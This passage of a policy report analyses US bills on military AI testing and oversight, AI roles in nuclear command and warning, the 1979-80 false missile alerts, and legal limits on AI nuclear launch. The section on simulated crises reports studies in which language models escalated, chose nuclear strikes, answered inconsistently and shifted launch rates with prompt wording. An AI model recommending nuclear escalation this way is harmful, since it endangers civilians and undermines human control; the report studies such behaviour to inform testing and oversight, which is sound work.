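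Kelly's bill would require weapons to keep data on how they chose targets, including the "decision logic" and what the operators did. These records would help investigations like the one into the Minab school strike. Engineers can easily log the model version, the input, the recommendation, and how long the operator took to approve it. The decision logic is harder to record because nobody can fully reconstruct how a large neural network reached an answer. The bill doesn't specify how long the department must keep the records, which matters if an inquiry starts months later.

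The Coons-Reed bill has twelve testing criteria, many of which closely follow the 2023 directive. They include realistic operational tests, repeated cyber tests, checks for unexpected behavior, controls that trained operators can understand, and new tests when the system changes. None sets a pass mark. The bill's important change is to make the director of the testing office ensure that covered systems meet the criteria, whether or not they are on the oversight list. Small programs that are now left off the list would therefore come under independent scrutiny.

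The office probably could not do this work. The 2025 cuts left each staff member with more programs, and the bill would add an unknown number of AI tools without adding staff. The director would probably have to accept the services' own reports for most systems. Congress would need to fund the duty or limit it to the riskier level.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would review the weapon alone before development and consult the vice chairman before fielding. The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board, which is meant to speed things up. Writing this version of the review into law would make the review harder to abolish but leave fewer officials who could refuse approval.

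Kelly's bill, by contrast, would require the director of the testing office to certify an autonomous weapon that can work without human supervision before anyone could field it. This would be a major new power for an office that can now only report bad results. The Arms Control Association's account of the committee's text doesn't mention such a certification.

A Coons-Reed verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". For a tool with monthly updates, one verification could cover 36 versions. Retesting under the bill's criteria might catch a bad update, but only if the director orders it. However, the bill would also require a review of weapons that were exempt under the directive, as if the military had never deployed them, unless they fall under the bill's own exceptions.

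The Coons-Reed bill allows the under secretary to waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters presumably meant "no longer than", but as written, the clause doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

A larger problem is that the exceptions also apply to testing. The bill exempts several kinds of weapon from its general policy, including supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks, and its testing criteria cover only systems subject to that policy. The 2023 directive exempts defensive weapons from senior review but still requires testing. The bill wouldn't cancel that requirement, but the department could, and the new statute wouldn't then require these weapons to be tested.

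Another exception covers "systems that are not weapon systems". The department could argue that this exempts the launcher-finding software, even though the bill elsewhere covers AI capabilities in general. Opponents could answer that the exceptions apply only to autonomous weapons. The bill doesn't clearly define "artificial intelligence capability", and a definition would prevent this dispute.

Weapons without continuous human monitoring can also qualify for an exception. The secretary must find that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days. If any committee objects, the exception doesn't apply. This veto would give a few legislators a powerful check, but it may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive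 decision on its own, and a single committee's veto would be even harder to defend. A legally safer version would bar the weapon until Congress had received the test results and a fixed period had passed.

Kelly's version of the incident database would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses, including cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent and a human stopped the attack. These cases are especially valuable because they show how often the human check is needed. The bill uses aviation safety reporting as its model and lets operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Congress would get a classified briefing at least every six months. A rise in reports could mean worse software or more honest crews, so the briefing should also include hours of use.

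*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) credits Congress with steps on military AI but argues that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. The exemption for defensive weapons could be one. An interceptor fired over a city can kill people on the ground if it mistakes an airliner or a delivery drone for a missile. Schiff's bill would require the senior review for such weapons whenever their engagement zone includes a densely populated area.

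### What the House proposed

The House Armed Services Committee's bill takes a lighter approach. It would order the department to update its own policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, but would leave most of the content to the officials who write it. The committee print lists the policy update as section 1513, next to a section on deploying AI models rapidly. An earlier section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

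The House proposal reaches further than the Senate's in one respect. It would require the revised policy to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. This includes AI for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending an attack. The policy would almost certainly cover the launcher-finding software and the planning tools from the Air Force's experiments. Bryan Clark called this broader coverage a "big change".

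Clark wants some governance because a traditional planning staff has checks built into it. An intelligence officer, a weapons specialist and a lawyer notice different mistakes in the same plan. If one AI tool does most of their work, the commander gets a single answer whose reasoning is almost impossible to inspect. A rule could restore some of the checks by requiring different people to approve the target and the weapon.

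The weakness of the House's approach is that the department would write the rule, so it could comply by adding planning tools to the directive and then requiring very little of them. Combining the Senate's greater certainty about content with the House's greater certainty about coverage would serve oversight better than either approach alone.

### What reached the final bill

By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then produced the final bill, and its House text is dated 8 December.

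It is not yet clear whether the final bill kept, changed or dropped the main rules on human judgment, or whether it extended Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives text lists neither provision under the titles on procurement and on research and testing. That is little evidence that they were dropped, since the House had its AI policy section in the cyberspace title and the Senate had its rules in title XVI. The answer should be in those later titles and in the joint explanatory statement, where negotiators usually explain what they did with each chamber's proposals.

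Some narrower provisions on autonomy survived. Section 113 concerns standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, section 226 concerns operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and section 225 would require test corridors for small drones. Section 234 covers a pilot program on tools to protect the data AI systems use.

The Senate committee had also included two limits on travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering. Neither is in the final research title, so negotiators either dropped them or moved them elsewhere. The incident database probably had the best chance of passing among the broader AI proposals, because both chambers had a version of it. The detailed Senate rules had no counterpart in the House bill, and the Arms Control Association judged in the summer that their final passage was uncertain.

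### Choices in drafting a rule

If Congress wants to prevent the military from fielding the launcher-finding software without an operational test, it could prohibit fielding until the test is complete or require a report on every tool that the military fields untested. A reporting requirement is easier to pass and doesn't delay anything. It also suits unanswered questions, such as whether AI erodes soldiers' essential skills, a question raised in a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton. But a report arrives after the decision, and the department often sends reports late. A prohibition makes more sense here because the value of testing before use is well established.

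Congress must also decide how to define compliance. A rule that "a person must approve each target" is clear, but it would make some missile defenses useless, and an operator could comply by clicking "yes" 200 times an hour. "Appropriate human judgment" can fit any weapon, which also makes it difficult to enforce. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote. Copying the phrase into law would fix only the second problem. As a reasonable compromise, the statute could list what operators must be able to do, and the testing office could publish the pass marks for each type of weapon.

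In a war, officials might evade a rule that has no waiver by calling a new weapon an experiment. A waiver would at least leave a signed, dated record. Slotkin's version is a good starting point because only the secretary can sign it and Congress gets an unclassified notice. But it has no limit on renewals, so an emergency waiver could last for decades. Congress could allow one renewal and require a new law after that. Gillibrand's bill sets useful deadlines for notice, which must come 15 days before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it.

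None of the four main bills enforces its rules by restricting funds. This matters because it is hard to see who could take the department to court for skipping a test. Lawmakers could add a restriction like the one in section 802 of the Senate committee's own bill, which limits funds until the department reports on and revises how it buys software. But these restrictions often last only a year, and lawmakers then have to agree to renew them.

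A short clause could combine these choices. It could forbid the department to field AI that recommends or attacks targets until an independent tester had signed a report on the current version, giving the number of trials, failures and untested conditions. The secretary could waive this requirement for 90 days but would have to notify Congress within five days. The clause would also freeze a tenth of the responsible under secretary's travel budget while any report was overdue.

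### Objections to legislating

The department's simplest objection, which it raised against Slotkin's bill, is that it already follows the limits Congress has in mind. If that is true, the bill should require very little change, and the law would still apply under a different secretary.

Delay is a more serious problem. If 600 tools needed verification every three years, the under secretary would have to verify 200 a year, or about four a week. The under secretary would soon be signing automatically, or soldiers would have to wait for useful software. But this is mainly a reason not to treat all AI alike. A maintenance scheduler doesn't need the same review as a targeting tool, and testers could retest a small update in a few days using recorded data if the program had prepared the data in advance.

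Many officials fear that China will field AI faster if the United States restricts its own use of AI. They may be right, and moving too slowly can lose lives just as carelessness can. The sponsors evidently share the concern, since the Coons-Reed bill would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and Slotkin's opens by calling for aggressive adoption. However, fielding a weapon first is an advantage only if it works. If an enemy discovers that painted plywood fools the launcher-finding software, fielding that software early helps the enemy more than the United States. The Senate committee's bill would also require yearly reports on what American-designed chips contribute to China's military, which could replace some of the guesswork in this debate.

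Others object that Congress would be interfering in command. The objection is reasonable for rules that tell a commander how to conduct a particular attack, and Schiff's requirements for a commander's independent review in certain engagements come close to that. It is much weaker against rules on testing before fielding. Congress has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and it has required operational testing of major weapons for decades without directing combat.

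The last objection is that the technology will change faster than the law. Bill Bender's worry that restrictions might not be loosened in time is fair, and the bills handle it differently. Slotkin's bill ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023, and Schiff's freezes the department's ethical principles as of January 2025. This would stop the administration from weakening either document but would also lock in their mistakes. The Coons-Reed bill refers to several current policies "or successor" versions, which keeps the law up to date but lets the department change part of what the law requires by rewriting its own documents.

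Congress can avoid some of this by requiring testing in law without specifying the methods. Kelly's bill does so by giving the testing office 18 months to publish standards, which the office could presumably revise later. Lawmakers can also use the annual defense authorization act to fix rules that no longer make sense. They don't reliably do this, but having the most technical requirements expire after five or six years would force them to review those rules.

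## Deciding which nuclear tasks AI may perform

Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons usually cover the decision to launch, but most software in nuclear command and control is only distantly connected to that decision. The term "AI in nuclear command" includes both a program that predicts when a radio will break and one that counts incoming missiles for the president. A single rule for both would be too strict for the radio or too loose for the missile count. It is more useful to assess each task separately, by how many people and independent sources could catch a software error before it led to a launch.

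### Eight tasks and their distance from a launch

| Task | What AI could add | How it could fail | Distance from a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and cyber defense | Predict breakdowns and spot intruders | Misses a failing part, or disconnects a healthy communications link | Usually far |
| Intelligence | Find missile launchers and submarines in large amounts of data | Mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack | Far, but the error makes later alarms more believable |
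| Early warning | Tell missile launches from other sources of heat | Raises a false alarm, or discards a real launch | Several human checks, all within minutes |
| Attack assessment | Combine sensor data to estimate an attack's size, origin and targets | Produces a confident but wrong account | One emergency conference |
| Targeting and planning | Match weapons to targets and revise plans quickly | Picks a wrong target, or leaves out a limited option | Far in peacetime, close in a crisis |
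| Advice to the president | Summarize the evidence and compare options | Omits a doubt, or favors escalation | One person's decision |
| Authentication of orders | Detect forged voices or messages | Accepts a false order, or blocks a real one | Only the launch crews |
| Launch | Carry out an order when people can't | Fires without a valid order | None |

Even maintenance, which looks like the safest task for AI and could help sustain an aging nuclear force, carries risks. A faulty part can produce false data rather than just stop working, as a computer chip did in 1980. Cyber-defense software could also cut off a warning radar that it misidentified as under attack. In a crisis, officers who lost contact with the radar might suspect that an enemy had struck it.

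The launcher-finding software could do intelligence work if the launchers carried nuclear missiles. If it mistook fuel trucks for launchers, it might report that 40 launchers had left their bases when only 10 had. Nobody would launch a missile because of that count, but officials might decide that an attack was likely and then be more willing to believe a false alarm.

Planners write most nuclear options in peacetime, when experts have months to find mistakes. Experts would have far less time if the president asked for a new option during a crisis, which is also when fast planning software would be most attractive.

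AI has little to offer in authenticating orders. Ordinary cryptography can check exactly whether a code matches, while a machine-learning system would give only a probability that the order was real. Automating the launch itself would also add little, and nobody could undo its mistakes. The main argument for it is that it would guarantee retaliation after a first strike had killed the country's leaders, but submarines at sea already make a first strike unlikely to succeed.

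### What Strategic Command has said about AI

US Strategic Command runs the nuclear forces and operates their command and communications system. Admiral Richard Correll took charge of the command in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). At its 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll described a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernization. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports that he said the effort included new nuclear command and communications systems and the integration of AI and autonomous systems.

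Correll's description confirms that AI is part of the modernization plans but doesn't specify its tasks. The description would fit both a maintenance scheduler and an attack-assessment tool.

A 2025 statement is just as easy to overinterpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* quotes a STRATCOM plan to build an "automated and AI-ready capability" to fill some gaps. STRATCOM also manages the military's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, so the planned software may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

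Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, may be another way for AI to enter nuclear warning. Before his confirmation, Correll wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that his command was working with Space Command on Golden Dome's requirements, which include threat warning and attack assessment. The House Armed Services Committee has separately asked for a briefing by March 2027 on commercial satellite terminals for Golden Dome, including terminals that use AI to combine sensor data.

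A missile shield can tolerate more false alarms than nuclear warning can. Firing an interceptor at a false track wastes money, but the same track on a nuclear warning display could bring the president into an emergency call. If the two systems share data, AI that the department tested for missile defense could influence nuclear warning without being tested separately for that use. A committee could ask Correll to list the command's AI tools, the task each one performs, and every system that receives its output.

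### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. In general, if *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

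Better detection would barely change this result. Even if a system caught every attack, 99 percent of its alarms would be false, because peaceful days vastly outnumber attacks. For an alarm to have about a 50 percent chance of being real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to around one in a million days.

AI might achieve such a rate, but testers could hardly prove it. They would need about three million days, or 8,200 years, without a false alarm, according to the sample-size rule for tests without failures. They could replay old sensor data faster than real time, but even 50 years of recordings without a false alarm would only rule out rates above about one in 6,000 days. They could simulate many more days, but simulations can't include a natural event that nobody has thought of.

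The detection rate is also hard to test. Sensors have recorded many missile tests but never a massive nuclear attack on the United States, so an AI system would have to learn from simulations what one looks like.

In a crisis, if officials think the chance of attack that day has risen to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. The increase comes entirely from their judgment about the enemy, because the sensors are no more accurate than before. If that judgment rests on a wrong count of missile launchers, an intelligence error and a false alarm can reinforce each other.

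### How independent sensors help

Suppose the United States has two warning systems with the same error rates, and officers treat an attack as real only if both report it on the same day. If their false alarms are independent, both will give false alarms on about one day in 100 million. A joint alarm would then be about 99 percent likely to be real. But the chance of missing an attack doubles, from 1 to 2 percent.

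Two fairly ordinary systems produce this large improvement. Testing is also easier, though still hard, because each system needs about 30,000 clean days (82 years) instead of three million.

The gain depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. Suppose engineers install the same AI software in both, and 1 percent of each system's false alarms come from a flaw in that software that affects both at once. Joint false alarms become about 100 times as common, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls back to about 49 percent.

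| Warning system | Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system, false alarm one day in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| One system, false alarm one day in a million | 1 in a million | 50% |
| One system, false alarm one day in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Two independent systems | 1 in a million | 99% |
| Two systems, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 in a million | 49% |
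| Two systems, 10% of false alarms shared | 1 in a million | 9% |

Two systems built by different companies can share a flaw if both companies train their models on the same simulated attacks or start from the same commercial model. A single program that summarizes data from both sensors for the president would create the same problem at the last step. Testing each system separately would miss a shared flaw, so testers would have to give both systems the same unusual inputs and see whether they fail together.

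### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The United States has already had false warnings of missile attack. In June 1980, John Stennis, the chairman of a Senate committee, asked Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate two recent ones. They produced classified and public versions of their report in under four months. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described a warning network that already relied on computers to analyze sensor data and send the results to command posts.

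When something looked wrong, officers at four command posts held conferences at three levels. The senators counted these conferences from January 1979 to 30 June 1980.

| Type of conference | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Evaluate harmless events and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Evaluate detections that might threaten North America | 147 |
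| Threat assessment | Bring in more senior officials and protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 (none had ever taken place) |

The officers therefore evaluated a possible threat about twice a week. If threat assessment conferences continued at four every 18 months, and the chance of an attack on any given day was one in a million, only about one conference in 7,300 would concern a real attack.

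The four conferences had different causes. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, wrongly identified an old rocket body falling from orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* has a picture of the station. Human error caused the November 1979 conference. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles, which were part of a training exercise. A hardware fault caused the June 1980 conference.

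On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape, and the network sent the simulated data out widely. The president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for people to doubt the warning.

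At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command post received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

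A chip had failed in a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The broken chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD couldn't see what it was sending, so its officers didn't know why Strategic Air Command was calling.

All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

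- The displays fed directly by the sensors showed no missiles.
- The reported attack followed no sensible pattern.
- Different posts were receiving different numbers.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter about a third incident, on 28 May, which had lasted only six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) also records that engineers changed the software after 3 June to recognize the error if it returned. It returned on 6 June, but the software did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The emergency command plane at Andrews Air Force Base taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

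Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' mistake. This seems right for June 1980, but that mistake was easy to recognize because random twos don't look like a Soviet war plan. An AI system that combined all the sensor data and sent every post the same account could produce a plausible error that looked identical everywhere. Of the three clues, only the direct sensor displays would remain.

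The 1979 training tape was closer to this case because it showed a realistic attack, and the raw sensor data revealed that the attack wasn't real. The most important lesson for AI is that trained officers should still see that data, even when software could summarize it better.

The senators also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. This worry applies to AI too. An enemy might deliberately feed a warning system strange inputs, either to hide an attack or to make the crews distrust a true alarm.

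The inquiry is still a good example of oversight. The senators asked for counts of false messages from the computers and found that nobody had kept records of them before June. NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. Engineers were also building a site for testing software away from the live computers.

Although the report supports caution, officials who now want to buy AI faster could also fairly cite it. Hart and Goldwater complained that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years, and they wanted an exemption. But the senators also wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. Today NORAD is responsible for warning, but Correll's answers list both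 missile threat assessment and nuclear operations among Strategic Command's duties. Committees should ask whether one AI tool would be used for both.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The warning computers of 1980 only reported numbers, but a language model could also recommend a response to officials. Researchers have tested how these models behave in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The models chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with ten runs in each of three scenarios.

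All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare: GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one, and such attacks made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and its output once included the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. The study is still useful as an early demonstration that safety training makes a large difference and that average behavior can mask rare, terrible choices.

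In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more demanding game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with both sides moving at once. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from its announced intention.

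At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

The result most relevant to missile warning is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in 17 percent of games without one. A short test with no time pressure would have made it look restrained. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be sure how much of the difference came from time pressure. The sample was also small, as only nine games had no deadline.

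Payne's game also included accidents, in which the computer replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme nuclear step and an accident escalated it to all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe the all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

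Two studies from August 2026 asked simpler questions many more times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put each question to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. They work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision software.

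On the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the countries' policies.

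The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and diplomacy the second. Consistency alone would not make a model safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

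The study is limited because the models had to pick from a short list. In a small follow-up that allowed them to reject every option, they did so on 19 percent of the crisis questions. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

The second study shows that a small change in instructions can affect the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models one move in a board game against an enemy who had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. The launch rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, and was 37 percent with an instruction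 to reason in Japanese.

Each figure comes from 30 runs, so a model that never launched could still have a true launch rate of almost 10 percent. The game also represents a real crisis poorly, because launching guarantees victory at no risk and the prompt tells the model that its leaders expect to win. Still, the instruction about language looks harmless, and a program office might not think to retest a model after adding it.

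GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies. It chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games, and launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs. The model looks cautious or reckless depending on the rules of the game, so it would be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the chance that a model would recommend nuclear war.

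None of the studies tested a tool that Strategic Command uses, and companies have since released newer models. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how to test a military system than of how one would behave. Testers would need to set realistic deadlines, repeat each run many times, and make small wording changes that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Whether AI would make nuclear decisions safer

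A good argument for AI is that it could add to the few minutes a president might have to decide on a launch. Software that identified a false alarm in seconds could spare the president the decision, and faster analysis of a real attack would leave more time to think.

AI could also prevent human mistakes. If a tired technician loaded the wrong tape, software could notice that the attack on the screen matched last month's exercise. Rivera and colleagues also note the claim that models can handle more information than people and make less emotional decisions. It is doubtful that less emotional decisions would be safer. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that models may lack an equivalent.

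Critics reply that leaders may not get the time that AI saves. Suppose checking the sensors takes six minutes and AI cuts this to two. The president gains four minutes to decide if commanders keep the same deadline for an answer, but gains nothing if they expect the answer four minutes earlier. The department could measure the effect in exercises by timing how long officials deliberate with and without the tool.

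Over-trust is the harder problem. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely on a model's advice may come to approve it with little thought, which would effectively leave the model in charge. Automation bias tends to grow as a tool becomes more accurate, and its users lose practice at making the judgments themselves. If software had correctly settled 99 percent of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and 1980, the crews would have worked through only one or two themselves and been much less prepared for the training tape.

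In a memo quoted by Time, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on "ambiguous computer information". His assurance depends on the information looking ambiguous, but a language model can describe a false attack in clear, confident prose, and a commander might see no reason to doubt it.

On the evidence so far, AI is more likely to improve safety when it adds a check than when it replaces one. A program that compares NORAD's outgoing messages with the incoming sensor data would have caught the 1980 error. It wouldn't need to be very sophisticated, since NORAD's own remedy was ordinary software and an extra screen. The argument for AI is weakest where the AI would give a single answer under a deadline, because testers can't collect enough realistic cases and the user has no time to check the answer.

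### Where to draw the lines

AI could reasonably do most maintenance, cyber-defense and intelligence work after normal testing. It should not be able to disconnect a nuclear communications link without a person's approval. Intelligence reports should state when a count comes from software, so that an official judging the chance of an attack knows how far to trust it.

In early warning and attack assessment, AI could flag a possible launch or a doubtful alarm. Crews should still be able to see the raw data, and separate models should interpret the satellite and radar data so that one fault does not corrupt both sources. A single system that combined everything would be cheaper and probably more accurate on an ordinary day, but this protection is worth the extra cost.

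For planning, AI could draft options in peacetime if specialists check each one. A new option written by AI during a crisis should go to the president only if people have had time to verify its targets and likely effects.

A tool that advises the president could find documents, calculate arrival times and show the source of each fact. It should not recommend whether to use or threaten nuclear weapons while its answers change from one run to the next. This limit will be difficult to maintain, because a summary can influence a reader through what it puts first or leaves out. Tests with planted errors should therefore include omissions as well as false statements.

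Authentication and launch should stay free of AI. Exact codes and trained crews already do these jobs, and no one could correct a mistaken launch at a later step.

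## Putting limits on nuclear AI into law

Congress has not yet banned letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, although members have been proposing a ban since 2023. The main texts are a bill to deny funding for such a launch, a statement of policy, a bill that also covers the choice of targets, and a clause in the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill. Small differences in wording determine whether each would stop only machines that fire missiles on their own or also restrict software used to inform the president of what is happening.

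### Four texts on nuclear launch

Senator Ed Markey and three House members proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023. The bill had support from both parties but never became law. According to the news site TechYes, it would have denied federal funds for using an autonomous weapons system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for a launch.

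Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act is law, but it only states a policy and does not order anyone to do anything. An official who ignored it would face awkward questions but few other consequences.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Her office's press release, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), describes an "absolute prohibition" on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. Her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) lists the ban under section 6.

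However, section 3 lists the same two uses among "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. If Congress enacted section 3 without section 6, an under secretary could approve the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The sections could be separated because Gillibrand had no cosponsors and planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

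The committee's clause is part of section 1647 of the U.S. Senate defense bill. "Except as may be provided in another statute", the secretary of defense may not use autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The word "autonomy" is useful because it covers a simple automatic trigger that uses no machine learning. But the clause binds only the secretary and, presumably, the department the secretary controls. It doesn't mention the White House, whose staff could ask a commercial chatbot whether to launch.

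| Text | Status | What it forbids | How a breach might come to light | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Never enacted | Federal spending on a launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control | Audits of spending | Loss of funds for that use |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Law | Nothing, as it only declares policy | Questions at hearings | None |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | AI for nuclear launch and target selection | Logs, notices to Congress, contractors' incident reports | None in the official summary |
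| Senate committee clause | In the committee's June 2026 text | AI or autonomy for the decision to launch | Annual report, incident repository | None |

Two other Senate bills would also limit AI's role in nuclear weapons use. Senator Slotkin's would prohibit using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Senator Schiff's would prohibit removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk. Schiff's approach would keep a person involved in the decision but could still let AI perform most of the tasks that go into making it.

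### Whether the clause is in the final bill

As with the committee's other AI rules, it is not yet clear whether the nuclear clause survived in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the final bill.

The committee's version would add section 4577 to title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Staff can search the final bill for that number, but they should also search for "nuclear weapon" in case negotiators moved or renumbered the clause. If they find the clause, they should check whether the final bill also includes its exceptions.

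The idea has had support from both parties since 2023, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language. But the clause was in a long autonomous weapons section that might not pass. If negotiators dropped that section to avoid a fight over testing, the nuclear clause would be lost too unless someone acted to keep it.

The committee's vote shows little about support for the clause because members were voting on an entire $1.15 trillion defense bill. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand, Slotkin and Kelly among those opposed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. All three had proposed limits on military AI.

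### Testing the texts on three systems

Consider three invented systems:

- An automatic launcher watches for nuclear explosions and lost communications. If it calculates that a first strike has killed the country's leaders, it fires missiles at targets that planners chose years earlier.
- A target picker draws up a list of 50 targets during a crisis. An officer approves the list before it goes to the president.
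- A warning tool combines satellite and radar data and tells the president that an attack is under way. It doesn't recommend a response.

The 2023 bill and Gillibrand's would both prohibit the use of the automatic launcher. The Senate clause almost certainly would too, although its wording leaves some room to argue otherwise. Section 1647 applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in certain steps of lethal targeting. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets", and the launcher doesn't select any. The section also covers AI that supports a "decision to engage", but it defines this as a determination by a human official, and no human makes that determination with the launcher.

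A court would probably reject this reading because the nuclear clause would then forbid very little. Still, Congress could easily remove the doubt by stating that the clause applies to every system.

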